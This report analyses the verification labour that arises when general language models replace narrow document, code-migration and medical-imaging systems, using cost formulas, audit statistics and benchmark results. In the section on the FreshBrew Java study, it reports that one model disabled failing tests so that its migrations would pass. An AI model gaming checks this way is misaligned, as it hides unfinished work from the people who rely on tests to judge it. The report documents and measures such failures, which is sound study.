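# Verification labor created when language models replace narrow task-specific systems

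## What changes when a general model replaces a specialised system

Organisations increasingly use large language models for jobs that specialised software used to do, such as reading invoices, updating old code or interpreting medical images. A narrow system is software built or trained for one task, with a fixed set of possible outputs. A general model is a large language model, with or without image input, that performs the task by following a written instruction (a prompt). A general model is usually quicker to set up because nobody has to collect training examples or write rules first, but people still have to check whether the results are right. This work is called verification labor, and the amount needed depends heavily on what the software returns along with its answer.

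Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned the log of a work shift into a structured summary. A compliance dashboard, an audit trail and the incoming crew all relied on the summary, so a data contract fixed the sections it had to contain. The engineers put the whole log and the required format into one prompt and had a working demonstration within days. Every output was valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, and loaded without an error, but none had content in every required section. Sections that appeared in one summary were missing or empty in the next, and the team could find no pattern. A crew member reading such a summary could not have known whether a section was missing or empty because there was nothing to report or because the model had left something out.

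The team then spent a few hours listing every output field in a spreadsheet and checking whether its value already existed in the log. More than half of the fields were copies: timestamps, entry numbers, the severity the operator had assigned, and the operator's own description. Ordinary code now copies those. If the model returns a different severity, the program keeps the operator's value and records the mismatch. The model still supplies the judgments, such as which section an entry belongs in, what type of event it records, and whether an issue was still open at the end of the shift. Each judgment includes the number of its log entry so a reader can trace it back.

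The redesign raised the share of complete summaries from 0% to 47%. All the remaining failures came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions, and the code had left those sections blank. Once the engineers changed the code to state what it had examined and that it had found nothing, the share rose to 73% and then to 100%. These figures come from 15 synthetic logs and measure only whether each summary's sections exist and have content. The team reported no test of whether the model classified events correctly. Readers no longer need to check the copied fields, but they still have about as much checking to do on the model's judgments, with a pointer to the right log entry.

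### Three narrow systems

Microsoft's *Document Intelligence invoice model* processes invoices, utility bills and orders supplied as PDFs, scans or phone photographs. It combines optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of text into text, with models trained to find specific fields. It returns a structured record containing the words on the page, the tables with their coordinates, and invoice fields such as customer, due date, total and line items. Many of these values have a confidence score between 0 and 1. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores* explains that a score of 0.95 should mean the value is correct 19 times out of 20, and that a firm can use the score to choose which values a person checks.

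The invoice reader fails on poor scans and on layouts unlike its training documents. Where a firm has trained a model on its own forms, a separate document-type score drops when the layout is unfamiliar, which gives some warning. These custom models' scores are easy to misinterpret, because the field score covers the value's position on the page and a different score covers whether the OCR read the characters correctly. A clerk who checks only the field score can miss a misread digit.

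OpenRewrite updates source code using "recipes", sets of transformation rules that make the same change every time. According to OpenRewrite's *Lossless Semantic Trees (LST)*, the program first parses the code into a tree that records the type of each element and the spacing around it. A recipe then alters the tree, and the program prints the result back to text and overwrites the files that changed. The tree includes types because two logging libraries can use identical-looking commands, and a rule written for one must not change commands from the other.

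A specialised system's failures are mostly visible. May, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *FreshBrew*, ran OpenRewrite on 228 public Java projects that worked under Java 8 but broke under Java 17. The tool could not build a syntax tree for 69 of them. On the rest, it applied its rules and left the problems they didn't cover to a developer. Only 7.0% of all 228 projects then passed their tests, although May and colleagues note that OpenRewrite's makers never meant it to finish a migration alone.

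The medical system has the narrowest range of outputs of the three. The retina reader in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* photographs the eye and returns one of two findings: more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) detected, or not detected. If the pictures are still too poor after six attempts, it returns no diagnosis. Such a device can fail by missing disease, raising a false alarm or giving no result, and a trial can measure how often each happens. For an earlier device, the *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people with diabetes. The device detected 87.2% of the cases of disease, cleared 90.7% of the people without it, and obtained usable images from 96.1%. A clinic that buys it can therefore roughly estimate how often it will be wrong before using it on patients.

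### The properties that made checking cheap

Five properties help make specialised systems little work to check, though no system has all five. OpenRewrite, for instance, does not attach a probability to its edits.

| Property | Narrow system | Prompted general model by default | What a team can rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded output space | Fixed fields, rules or diagnoses | Free text, or valid JSON with gaps and invented values | Format checks; code or templates that write the final output |
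| Value tied to a place in the source | Page coordinates, or a position in the code | The value alone | Matching against OCR text; entry numbers |
| Usable confidence score | Common in document and image readers | None, or a weak one | A separate scoring model |
| Frozen version | Usual for medical devices; less so for hosted services | Ends when the host retires the model | Little, beyond retesting at each change |
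| Familiar failure modes | Missing rule, new layout, poor image | Plausible errors and shortcuts | Validation rules drawn from past failures |

Losing a bounded output space can affect the content of results as well as their format. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, observes that a language model prompted for a particular invoice field tends to produce a value even when the page has none. The shift-log prototype had the opposite fault and omitted content that was in the source. Both kinds of error pass a format check, so a person has to check the source to find them.

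One remedy is to give the model a smaller part of the job. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a migration of C++ projects in which the model extracts libraries, settings and dependencies from the old build file, which specifies how to assemble a program, and puts them into a fixed form. Templates, rather than the model, then write the new build file from that form. An error in the new file must therefore come from either a bad extraction or a bad template, and repairing a template corrects every project that uses it.

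Links to the source are also fairly easy to restore. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes running OCR alongside the general model and looking for each extracted value among the words on the page. No match is a strong sign of error, and several matches mean that the value's origin is ambiguous. Confidence scores are harder to restore, because a model's own stated confidence is a poor guide to which values are right. Microsoft's advice on choosing document tools notes that a team without scores must either accept all results or review all of them. Microsoft sells the managed alternative and so has an interest in saying this, but the point holds for any team with no other way to sort good outputs from bad. By August 2026, according to its *Azure Content Understanding GPT-5 Series Guide* (2026), Microsoft was supplying source links and confidence scores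 around general models, so customers can now buy both instead of building them.

In medical imaging, a score can come with a stated meaning. Transpara, a tool that reads mammograms, sorts examinations into risk bands. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports that its maker expects 0.25 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the lowest band and 167 per 1,000 in the highest. A hospital can compare those rates with its own results, but a prose description of the same image gives it no comparable figure to check.

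A frozen version is the hardest property to get back, since the host of a general model decides when to retire it. Narrow systems also differ in how stable their versions are. Microsoft states that its narrow document service is "updated continuously" and that changes can affect how features behave. Medical devices are controlled more strictly. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* used version 1.7.3 of Transpara, which by the manufacturer's account has the same algorithm as the version in the earlier MASAI trial, so evidence from one study carries over to the other. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a separate preregistered study, at eight primary care sites, that was run when the maker of a retina reader paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera. Freezing a version therefore means that each improvement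 waits for a new round of testing, which the maker pays for.

A general model can fail in ways that the usual checks miss. In the Java experiment, one general model disabled two failing tests. May and colleagues had anticipated this and also measured test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed the tests on 63.2% of the projects, but only 52.3% also kept their coverage within five percentage points of the original. For OpenRewrite, the rule-based tool, both figures were 7.0%. Someone therefore had to design a further check for the general model that the rule-based tool didn't need. Even by the stricter measure, the general model completed more than seven times as many migrations, and later models have overtaken the 2025 models tested. A developer who had to finish the remaining projects by hand would very likely prefer the general model,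 even with the extra check.

Rebuilding the lost properties takes engineering. Bloomberg's tool for a second migration, of Python packages, has about 4,300 lines of conventional code, 230 lines that connect to the language model, and about 3,600 lines of prompts and reference documents. These counts do not measure effort, as Corchero and colleagues caution, but they indicate how much of the design lies outside the model. The team had earlier used a model to sort packages into categories but stopped, partly because the same package could be put in different categories on different runs. As models improved, the engineers had them do more of the writing but still did not use them for validation.

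Another approach uses the general model to write the narrow system. Allain and Khelladi (2026), in *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs*, had three language models write reusable transformation rules instead of editing code directly. A developer can then inspect one rule and apply it many times with the same effect. The strongest model, GPT-5.4, wrote rules that applied widely and came close to the correct changes on most of the test sets, while the smaller models did poorly on complex migrations. Where this works, developers' effort shifts from checking each edit to checking each rule.

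### What narrow systems cost

The output of specialised systems took little work to check, but organisations first had to do the work of setting up and maintaining those systems. Microsoft recommends at least five labelled samples of each document variant for its custom document models, and separate models for forms that look different. When a supplier redesigns its invoice, somebody may have to label the new layout and retrain the model. Code tools need experts to write their rules, which is seldom worthwhile for rare cases. At Bloomberg, categories with about 20 or fewer code repositories did not justify their own automation. General models remove much of this work, especially where formats vary most.

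Human review also predates language models. Microsoft's guidance for its narrow document models recommends it for critical work, and it is established practice in breast screening. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes a programme in which two radiologists read every mammogram independently and a third settled their disagreements, a safeguard against human error that was unrelated to AI. Jin and colleagues, who work at the Singaporean bank OCBC, write that manual verification still accounts for most of the cost per document at most financial institutions, but not all of that can be attributed to general models. Few studies measure the difference that switching to a general model makes. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) notes that rigorous comparisons with older methods on the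 same data remain scarce. One such comparison, *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025), favours a language-model extractor for accuracy and adaptability and a layout-based method for cost.

### Kinds of verification labor

The most familiar kind of verification is the item check, in which a person examines one output before anyone uses it, for example by comparing an extracted total with the invoice. In an audit sample, someone checks randomly chosen outputs to estimate the error rate of the whole stream, which leaves most individual errors uncorrected. Re-querying means putting the same question to the model again, or to a second model, and comparing the answers. This is mostly automated, but a person usually has to settle the disagreements, and the comparison misses any error that appears in every answer.

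Other work concerns the system as a whole, such as prompt regression testing, which reruns a fixed set of cases after a prompt or model changes to see what got worse. This can become an ongoing task. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) comes from a company with more than a dozen products built on language models, many of them hosted by others. It describes manual evaluation at every model change as prohibitively expensive.

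Such tests need a test set of cases whose right answers have already been established. Training a narrow system requires labelled examples, and Microsoft's custom template models use those same labels to estimate their own accuracy. A team that only writes a prompt for a general model has no labels, so it must do part of the labelling it initially saved if it wants to measure how often the model is wrong.

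A clerk can still compare an invoice with a spreadsheet, but the obstacle is the cost of the clerk's time. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI whose output they could not check unaided. In one such method, a second AI system points out flaws in the first one's work, so a person has to judge only those objections.

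## How checking costs grow with volume, error rate and model changes

A firm choosing between a narrow system and a general model can estimate how many human hours each will take over a year or so. Most of those hours fall under four terms:

Hours = set-up + (number of changes × retesting time per change) + (volume × review share × time per check) + (volume × coverage × accepted-tier error × time lost per missed error)

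The firm does the set-up once but retests whenever the prompt or model changes. The time spent retesting depends on the size of the test set and the number of changes, so a firm that handles a thousand invoices a month may spend as long on it as one that handles a million.

The other two terms grow in proportion to volume. The review share is the fraction of outputs that the firm sends to a person. Coverage is the remaining fraction, which the firm accepts without review, and accepted-tier error is the error rate among those outputs. The time lost per missed error includes all the work of dealing with the mistake, such as reclaiming an overpayment from a supplier. The formula leaves out errors that reviewers fail to catch, so it understates the time lost to missed errors.

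A firm can trade the third term against the fourth by changing which outputs people review. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) describes how the company's communications team built a risk-scoring framework for speaking requests so that an automated agent could handle the low-risk ones and pass the rest to a human. Each request the agent handles alone saves a review but adds a small chance of an uncaught mistake.

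### Checking every field or checking a sample

Suppose a firm processes 100,000 invoices a month, each with 20 fields, and its clerks need 5 seconds to compare one field with the page. Checking all 2 million fields the system produces each month would take about 2,780 hours, which is full-time work for about 17 people.

Whether so much checking is worthwhile depends on the error rate. A clerk spends 83 minutes for each error found if one field in 1,000 is wrong, and almost 14 hours if one in 10,000 is. With a more accurate model, each check is therefore less likely to find an error but takes just as long. Checking a field saves time only when its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the time that would be lost to a missed error, exceeds the 5 seconds the check takes. At the same error rate, checking an invoice total might save time when checking a reference number would not.

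The alternative is an audit sample. Suppose a clerk checks 3,000 randomly chosen fields, which takes a little over 4 hours, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing 3,000 correct fields is (1 − p) to the power of 3,000. This chance is about 5% at an error rate of 0.1%, and smaller at higher rates. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. More generally, the rule of three states that when a sample of n items contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.)

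The necessary sample grows with the strictness of the firm's standard but not with the size of the stream, so the same 3,000 fields would serve a firm ten times as large. Showing that the error rate is below 0.01% takes 30,000 fields without errors and about 42 hours. A single error among the 3,000 fields raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 0.16%, and two errors raise it to 0.21%. To pass regularly, the firm also needs a system considerably better than its target. With a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, only 22% of 3,000-field samples would contain no errors.

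The 4-hour estimate may be optimistic, because a clerk has to open up to 3,000 invoices to check one field on each. At 30 seconds a field, the audit would take 25 hours. Checking all 20 fields on 150 invoices would be quicker, but it would provide weaker evidence because errors cluster. One bad scan, for example, can spoil half the fields on a page. Finding no errors in 150 invoices shows only that fewer than 2% of invoices contain an error.

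An audit can leave many errors uncorrected. An error rate of 0.1% would still mean 2,000 wrong fields a month. The sample covers 0.15% of all fields, so on average it would include three of those errors, and the other 1,997 would go through. If each of the 2,000 were on a different invoice, 2% of invoices would have a mistake. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) similarly notes that the error rate in chatbot answers is far lower per claim than per response, because most responses contain many claims.

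Concentrated errors are especially easy to miss. Suppose the model makes a systematic error, misreading the total on all 200 invoices that one supplier sends each month. The system is useless for that supplier, yet the 200 wrong fields make up only 0.01% of the stream, and a random sample of 3,000 has about a 26% chance of including at least one of them. The firm could sample each large supplier separately, but its auditing time would then grow with the number of suppliers.

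The result also applies only to the documents and the model that produced the sampled fields. If the host replaces the model, the new one may make different errors, and the old sample can't be used to estimate how many. New suppliers or redesigned invoices have the same effect even if the model stays the same. A change partway through the month also leaves fewer checks to judge the new model by. If the firm spreads its 3,000 checks evenly over 30 days and the model changes on day 20, only about 1,000 of them cover the new model, and the upper limit for its error rate is 0.3%. Each change therefore requires a new audit, which is why auditing belongs with retesting in the cost formula. Comparing the new version's error rate with the old one's can take a much larger sample.

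An item check avoids these problems because it concerns only the invoice in hand, whichever model read it, but it takes a lot of time at high volume. In the GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI reports that its finance team used an AI agent to review 24,771 tax forms (71,637 pages) and saved two weeks compared with the previous year. If each form had 20 fields and each field took 5 seconds to check, checking them all by hand would take about 690 hours. The time saved must therefore depend partly on how many forms people rechecked, which the announcement does not give.

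### When a narrow system repays its set-up

Suppose the same firm can choose between a narrow system, which takes 600 hours to set up and sends 10% of its fields to clerks for review, and a general model, which takes 60 hours to set up and sends 40%. The general model sends more because it cannot reliably flag doubtful values. In a month of 2 million fields, clerks would spend 278 hours reviewing the narrow system's output and 1,111 hours reviewing the general model's.

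The break-even volume is the narrow system's extra set-up time divided by the review time it saves per field. The narrow system takes 540 more hours to set up, or 1,944,000 seconds, and saves an average of 1.5 seconds per field, which is 30% of a 5-second check. It therefore breaks even after 1,296,000 fields, or about 65,000 invoices. That takes less than three weeks for a firm with 100,000 invoices a month, but more than five years for a firm with 1,000 a month, whose suppliers would probably have redesigned their invoices by then.

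The answer is very sensitive to the gap between the review shares. If the general model gains a good confidence score, or simply makes fewer errors, the firm can send fewer of its fields to a person. The break-even volume then rises steeply:

| General model's review share (narrow system: 10%) | Break-even in fields | Break-even in invoices | Time at 100,000 invoices a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.3 million | 65,000 | Under 3 weeks |
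| 20% | 3.9 million | 194,000 | About 2 months |
| 12% | 19.4 million | 972,000 | Almost 10 months |
| 10% or lower | None | None | The general model is cheaper at any volume |

Halving the general model's review share from 40% to 20% triples the break-even volume. The next eight percentage points multiply it by five.

When the two systems' review shares are close, small recurring tasks can determine which system takes less work overall. If the general model's review share is 12%, the narrow system saves the firm about 56 hours of checking a month. But if updating the narrow system for new layouts takes 50 hours a month more than retesting the general model, the net saving is under 6 hours, and the firm needs about eight years to recover the set-up time. At a review share of 40%, the same 50 hours would delay the break-even point by a day or two. Comparing only set-up and review time is therefore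 roughly accurate when the general model needs far more checking, but otherwise it can lead a firm to choose the wrong system.

Missed errors also affect the comparison, because a system with higher coverage accepts more outputs without human review. Suppose that 0.1% of the fields each system accepts are wrong and that each missed error takes half an hour to correct. The narrow system accepts 1.8 million fields a month and misses 1,800 errors, which take 900 hours to correct. The general model accepts 1.2 million and misses 1,200, which take 600 hours. Including this difference raises the original break-even from 65,000 invoices to about 101,000. Sending few outputs to a person is an advantage only if the accepted ones are reliable enough, and a firm has to measure both the share sent for review and the error rate among accepted outputs on its own documents.

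### Review time on longer work

Checking an invoice field can take nearly as long as typing it. For longer professional tasks, checking is usually a smaller part of the job, so a general model can save more time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this using OpenAI's benchmark of the same name, which covers knowledge work in 44 occupations, from accountants to nurses. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and other experts compared the model's deliverable with a human one without knowing which was which.

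On a subset of 220 tasks, professionals needed 404 minutes on average to do the work, at a wage cost of $361. Experts needed 109 minutes, or $86, to assess the result. GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the study, took about four and a half minutes, which makes it 90 times as fast as a person before counting any time spent checking its output. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the post that launched the benchmark, reported that frontier models were roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper, but noted that these figures leave out human oversight, iteration and integration into the workplace.

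To include the oversight, Patwardhan and colleagues modelled a professional who asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if it isn't good enough. With M for the model's time, R for review time, H for human time and w for the model's win rate, the expected time is:

T₁ = M + R + (1 − w) × H

In another version the professional asks up to n times, reviewing each attempt, before giving up and doing the work. A further attempt happens only if all the earlier ones failed, so the expected time becomes:

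Tₙ = (M + R) × [1 − (1 − w)ⁿ] / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

As n grows, the last part approaches zero and the expected time approaches (M + R) / w. The published results for repeated attempts match this limit. The speed-up is 404 minutes divided by the expected time, and a value below 1 means using the model is slower than working unaided.

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up with no review | Try once, then fix | Try repeatedly |
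|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

GPT-4o was 327 times faster than the expert before review, but using it lost time once review was included. Seven times out of eight, the expert spent 109 minutes reviewing a deliverable and then did the task anyway, and asking the model again only added more failed reviews. Using a model saves time when its win rate w is greater than (M + R) / H, where M is the model's time, R is the review time and H is the time the expert needs to do the task. That threshold is about 28% for these tasks, and it also applies when choosing between a second attempt and doing the work oneself. o4-mini was just above it and saved almost no time. The models with higher win rates were slower, but the extra few minutes of computing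 were small compared with the hours of human work they saved.

These models are now history, and later ones do far better. GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons in December 2025, and GPT-5.5 reached 84.9% in April 2026. Patwardhan and colleagues define a win as beating the human deliverable, but their 39.0% for GPT-5 is close to the 38.8% that OpenAI later gave for its wins and ties together, so the scores are roughly comparable. Putting them into the same formulas, and keeping GPT-5's model time, gives the following:

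| Model | Wins or ties | Try once, then fix | Try repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12x | 1.39x |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 1.75x | 2.52x |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.32x | 3.02x |
| A model that never loses | 100% | 3.56x | 3.56x |

Even a model that never loses makes the professional only about 3.6 times as fast, because the 109 minutes of review remain. An instant model would raise that limit to 3.7. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 worked at more than 11 times the speed of professionals, which allows for up to 37 minutes a task. If the model took 37 minutes, the limit would fall to about 2.8.

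By mid-2026 the leading models were probably close to this ceiling. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports Elo ratings instead of a win percentage, using GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The gap between two Elo ratings implies how often one side should win. Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1,000 and used a rotating panel of AI models as judges. The flagship GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748, which implies that it would beat the human deliverable about 99% of the time. At that win rate, the speed-up with one attempt is 3.4.

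The 99% is less reliable than the earlier percentages. GPT-5.5's rating of 1,494 on the same scale implies a win rate of 94%, but OpenAI had reported 84.9%. The AI judges may be more generous to AI work than human experts are, or the newer set-up may improve the model's performance. The difference hardly affects the time saved, because most of the remaining time is spent on review. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, about 45 points lower, which changed the speed-up by around 1%. Current ratings can no longer be converted into a win rate against people, because Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* fixes its scale to another model instead of a human baseline.

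### How far to trust the ceiling

The ceiling depends on the 109-minute figure, which is a rough estimate. Patwardhan and colleagues took it from software that recorded how long experts spent grading a task for the first time. The experts had to read an unfamiliar request and rank two or more deliverables, so someone checking a single answer to their own question might well be faster. But a professional who has to sign a report may take longer, because picking the better of two reports doesn't require tracing every number in them. The experts' judgments also varied, with two graders agreeing on 71% of comparisons.

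Patwardhan and colleagues note that their formulas understate the model's advantage in some ways. Professionals usually improve the prompt after a bad first attempt, so later attempts should succeed more often, and reviews should get quicker with practice. The formulas also omit the time supervisors often spend reviewing human work, and the possibility that the human deliverable is itself unsatisfactory. If human work needed the same 109 minutes of review, GPT-5's speed-up from one attempt would rise from 1.12 to 1.20, and the ceiling from 3.6 to 4.5. Organisations may already do much of the review counted in these figures.

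The assumption that a losing deliverable is worthless is even harsher. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losses, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% bad or catastrophic and judged the model's version better in 23%. If professionals had redone only the bad and catastrophic work, GPT-5 would have made them about 2.2 times as fast, instead of 1.12 times. Anyone willing to accept subpar work could therefore already have gotten a good part of the later models' gain from GPT-5.

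Other simplifications make the model look better. Win rates were highest on tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, so the tasks people had to redo were longer than average. But the published speed-ups can be reproduced from the averages alone, which treats failures as equally likely on short and long tasks. The tasks also came with full instructions and reference files. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length and it had to find the context itself, as employees often must. The human times are the professionals' own estimates, though other experts in the same occupations checked them.

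Set-up work done once can reduce the checking work on every later task. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote one general prompt that told GPT-5 to turn its files into images and inspect them before submitting them. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. If the main results improved by the same five points, the speed-up with one attempt would rise from 1.12 to about 1.19.

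People can go well past the ceiling only by reviewing less, either by checking each deliverable faster or by leaving some unchecked. With a model that never loses, reviewing one deliverable in ten would make the professional about 26 times as fast. With a real model, the errors in the other nine would go through, and the GDPval formulas don't account for them. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas leave out catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately expensive in some fields. Graders put about 3% of GPT-5's losses in that category, or roughly 1.8% of all its deliverables. At $86 a review, checking everything costs about $4,700 for each catastrophic deliverable reviewed. A wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud, two of the paper's examples of catastrophic mistakes, could easily cost more.

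## Checking extracted fields in document processing

When a firm cannot check every field extracted from its documents, software usually decides which ones to accept without review. For each field, the model extracts a value, a further step gives the value a confidence score, and the program compares the score with a threshold. Values at or above the threshold go straight into the firm's records, a practice banks call straight-through processing, and a clerk reviews the rest.

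The score is useful only if it separates right values from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct field scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a firm has to work at one. The relevant figures at that threshold are coverage (the share of fields accepted) and accepted-tier error (the share of accepted fields that are wrong). A stricter threshold normally lowers both. A score with a high AUROC can still save little work if a few wrong values score near the top, because a threshold strict enough to exclude them would also send most of the correct values to a clerk.

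Extraction accuracy also limits coverage. If 60% of a model's values are right and the firm tolerates errors in 10% of the fields it accepts, even a perfect score would let the firm accept at most 67% of the fields (60% divided by 0.9).

### How the OCBC system scores a field

The system Jin and colleagues developed at the bank OCBC uses general models to read documents and software to check the results. Two models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each receive an image of the page and a list of fields. For each field they find, they return a value and a stated confidence between 0 and 100. The software then converts the values and the OCR text to a standard form, so that formatting makes no difference, and looks for each value in the text. Two amounts match, for example, if they differ by no more than half a cent.

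Jin and colleagues then describe each value with three groups of measurements, which they call channels. The perception channel covers legibility. Its 11 measurements include the sharpness and contrast of the image around the value, the height of the print, and how far the model's reading differs from the OCR text. They also include a count of easily confused characters, such as 0 and O or 5 and S, and the model's stated confidence.

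The layout channel checks whether the value is where that field normally appears. The program looks for the nearest label, preferring a word to the left on the same line and then a word directly above. It divides the distance between label and value by the height of the label, so the size of the scan doesn't matter. It then retrieves the 50 past documents whose text occupies the most similar parts of the page and uses them to estimate how likely the field is to appear in this position. If the archive has no similar document, the program falls back on the field's typical position across all documents, which is much less informative.

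One test case shows why position matters. On a broadcaster's confirmation form, Gemini gave 08/06/2020 as the issue date, with a stated confidence of 99.5%. That was the print date in the footer. The text was clear, so no measure of legibility could have exposed the mistake. But issue dates rarely appear in footers, and the system gave the value a probability of only 8.3%. It gave 94.3% to the correct date, which Qwen had found.

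The validation channel uses rules to check that a date is possible, that net plus tax equals gross, and that an international bank account number has valid check digits. It also records whether the second model returned the same value. Agreement between the models was a strong signal, but the rules added little in these tests because most wrong values were well formed and the documents had no identifiers with check digits.

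A set of decision trees, trained on fields whose correct values are known, combines all 34 measurements into one probability that the extracted value is correct. When the two models disagree, the system keeps the value with the higher probability.

The last step, the gate, turns the probability into a decision about whether to accept the field. Setting its threshold requires a separate batch of labelled fields. For each possible threshold, a statistical procedure called Learn-Then-Test counts the errors among the fields that would be accepted and tests whether the true error rate could plausibly be above the firm's target, correcting for the number of thresholds tried. A small batch leaves more uncertainty about the error rate, so a firm with few labels has to use a stricter threshold. The resulting bound on the error rate holds only if new documents resemble the labelled batch. It doesn't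 depend on the quality of the decision trees, but with poor trees the gate accepts fewer fields.

### Whether a 10% error target would satisfy a bank

Jin and colleagues tested the system on three public collections: real invoices (DocILE), synthetic invoices (FATURA) and orders for advertising time (VRDU). The models' stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.74, and repeated sampling did no better. With the full added layer, AUROC rose to between 0.92 and 0.997, and coverage increased by even more.

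| Documents | Stated confidence, 5% error target | Full layer, 5% error target | Stated confidence, 10% error target | Full layer, 10% error target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 0.1–0.3% | 28.1% | 0.1–1.6% | 49.4% |
| Synthetic invoices | 0.1–1.4% | 68.4% | 0.1–7.0% | 72.3% |
| Advertising orders | 0.1–1.5% | 41.3% | 0.1–2.9% | 70.8% |

At a 10% target error rate, a firm relying on stated confidence could accept 0.1–7.0% of fields, and the added layer raises this to 49–72%. But a 10% error rate would almost certainly be too high for a bank. Jin and colleagues describe a single wrongly approved amount or account number as a critical financial and compliance error. On a real invoice with 20 fields, coverage of 49.4% means about ten accepted values, one of which would be wrong on average at the permitted error rate. If errors fell at random, about 65% of invoices would contain at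 least one wrong accepted value. The share would be lower if the errors clustered on a few invoices.

The 5% target is still too loose. The system would accept five or six values per invoice, with an average of one wrong value for every three or four invoices. Tightening the target from 10% to 5% also cuts coverage on the real invoices by almost half. Jin and colleagues report no target below 5%, and their data could hardly have supported one as strict as 0.1%. By the rule of three, supporting a 0.1% target would take about 3,000 accepted fields without an error. The real-invoice collection had only about 5,100 fields, and the system sent most of them to review.

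Only 52–64% of the models' raw values counted as correct, probably in part because the scoring is strict. For example, when Qwen added a radio station's call sign to the name of the company that owned the station, the whole value counted as wrong. Some of these errors would do a bank no harm, so the rate of harmful errors is lower than the measured error rate, though by an unknown amount.

The low raw accuracy also limits what any score could achieve. On the synthetic invoices, 63.9% of Gemini's values were correct, so a perfect score could have accepted about 71% of them at a 10% error target. The combined channels accepted 70.5% before Qwen's answers were used, so further improvement there would require a better extractor rather than a better score. On the real invoices, the limit for Gemini was about 60%, and the channels reached 42.6%. At a 5% target, they reached only 21.4% out of a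 possible 57%. The real invoices still produce many errors that look like correct values, and these reduce acceptance more when the target is stricter.

### Two readings by the same model

Kumar's system, ExtractConf, checks extracted values without a second model by giving GPT-4o two differently structured prompts for the same document. One prompt names a field and asks for its value. The other asks the model to list all the values it finds in the document. The first prompt can lead the model to invent values, while the second tends to miss values that are not prominent. If both prompts return the same value, neither fault is likely to explain it.

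A trained classifier combines this agreement with OCR quality, image sharpness, the model's token probabilities, and how far apart on the page the two readings were found. (Tokens are the pieces of text a model outputs, and it calculates a probability for each.) The classifier's AUROC was 0.928, compared with 0.896 for OCR measurements alone and 0.705 for average token probability alone. Kumar concludes that errors come mainly from the document, such as from unreadable print. But the footer date that misled Gemini was perfectly readable, so legibility can't explain every error.

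Kumar also reports 99.1% accuracy in the top confidence band at 80% coverage, which is impossible. The test set had only 267 fields, of which about 196 were correct. Eighty percent of the test set is 214 fields, and even if those included all 196 correct ones, accuracy would be 92%. The 99.1% figure fits a band of about 110 fields with one error, or roughly 40% of the test set. One error in 110 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%. ExtractConf may well be accurate enough for unattended use on some fields, but showing that would require a test several times larger.

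### Scores on unfamiliar documents

The strongest signal in the OCBC system was the number of similar layouts in the archive, so the system is weakest on new layouts. Jin and colleagues argue that a bank mostly receives the same forms repeatedly. A new form goes to a clerk, joins the archive, and becomes familiar after a few occurrences. This argument seems reasonable for a bank with steady suppliers, but less so for a firm that chose a general model because its documents vary.

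An entirely new type of document is a harder test. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash extract the values and trained a small open model to mark where each one appeared on the page. They used the small model's internal activity and an OCR check to calculate the probability that each value was right and, separately, the probability that its marked location was right. On the kinds of document used in training, a threshold of 0.90 accepted 45% of values, and 94.5% of those were correct.

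The same threshold gave very different results on other types of document. On notices about large shareholdings, it accepted 34% of values, of which 81.9% were correct. Accepting every value without review would have given 77.2% accuracy, so the score helped very little. A firm that expected about 5% of accepted values to be wrong would have had 18% wrong. On registration forms for foreign agents, 97.7% of accepted values were correct, but the threshold accepted only 16% of values. A firm that copies its threshold to a new document type can therefore end up with too many errors or too much review, and it can't tell which without labels.

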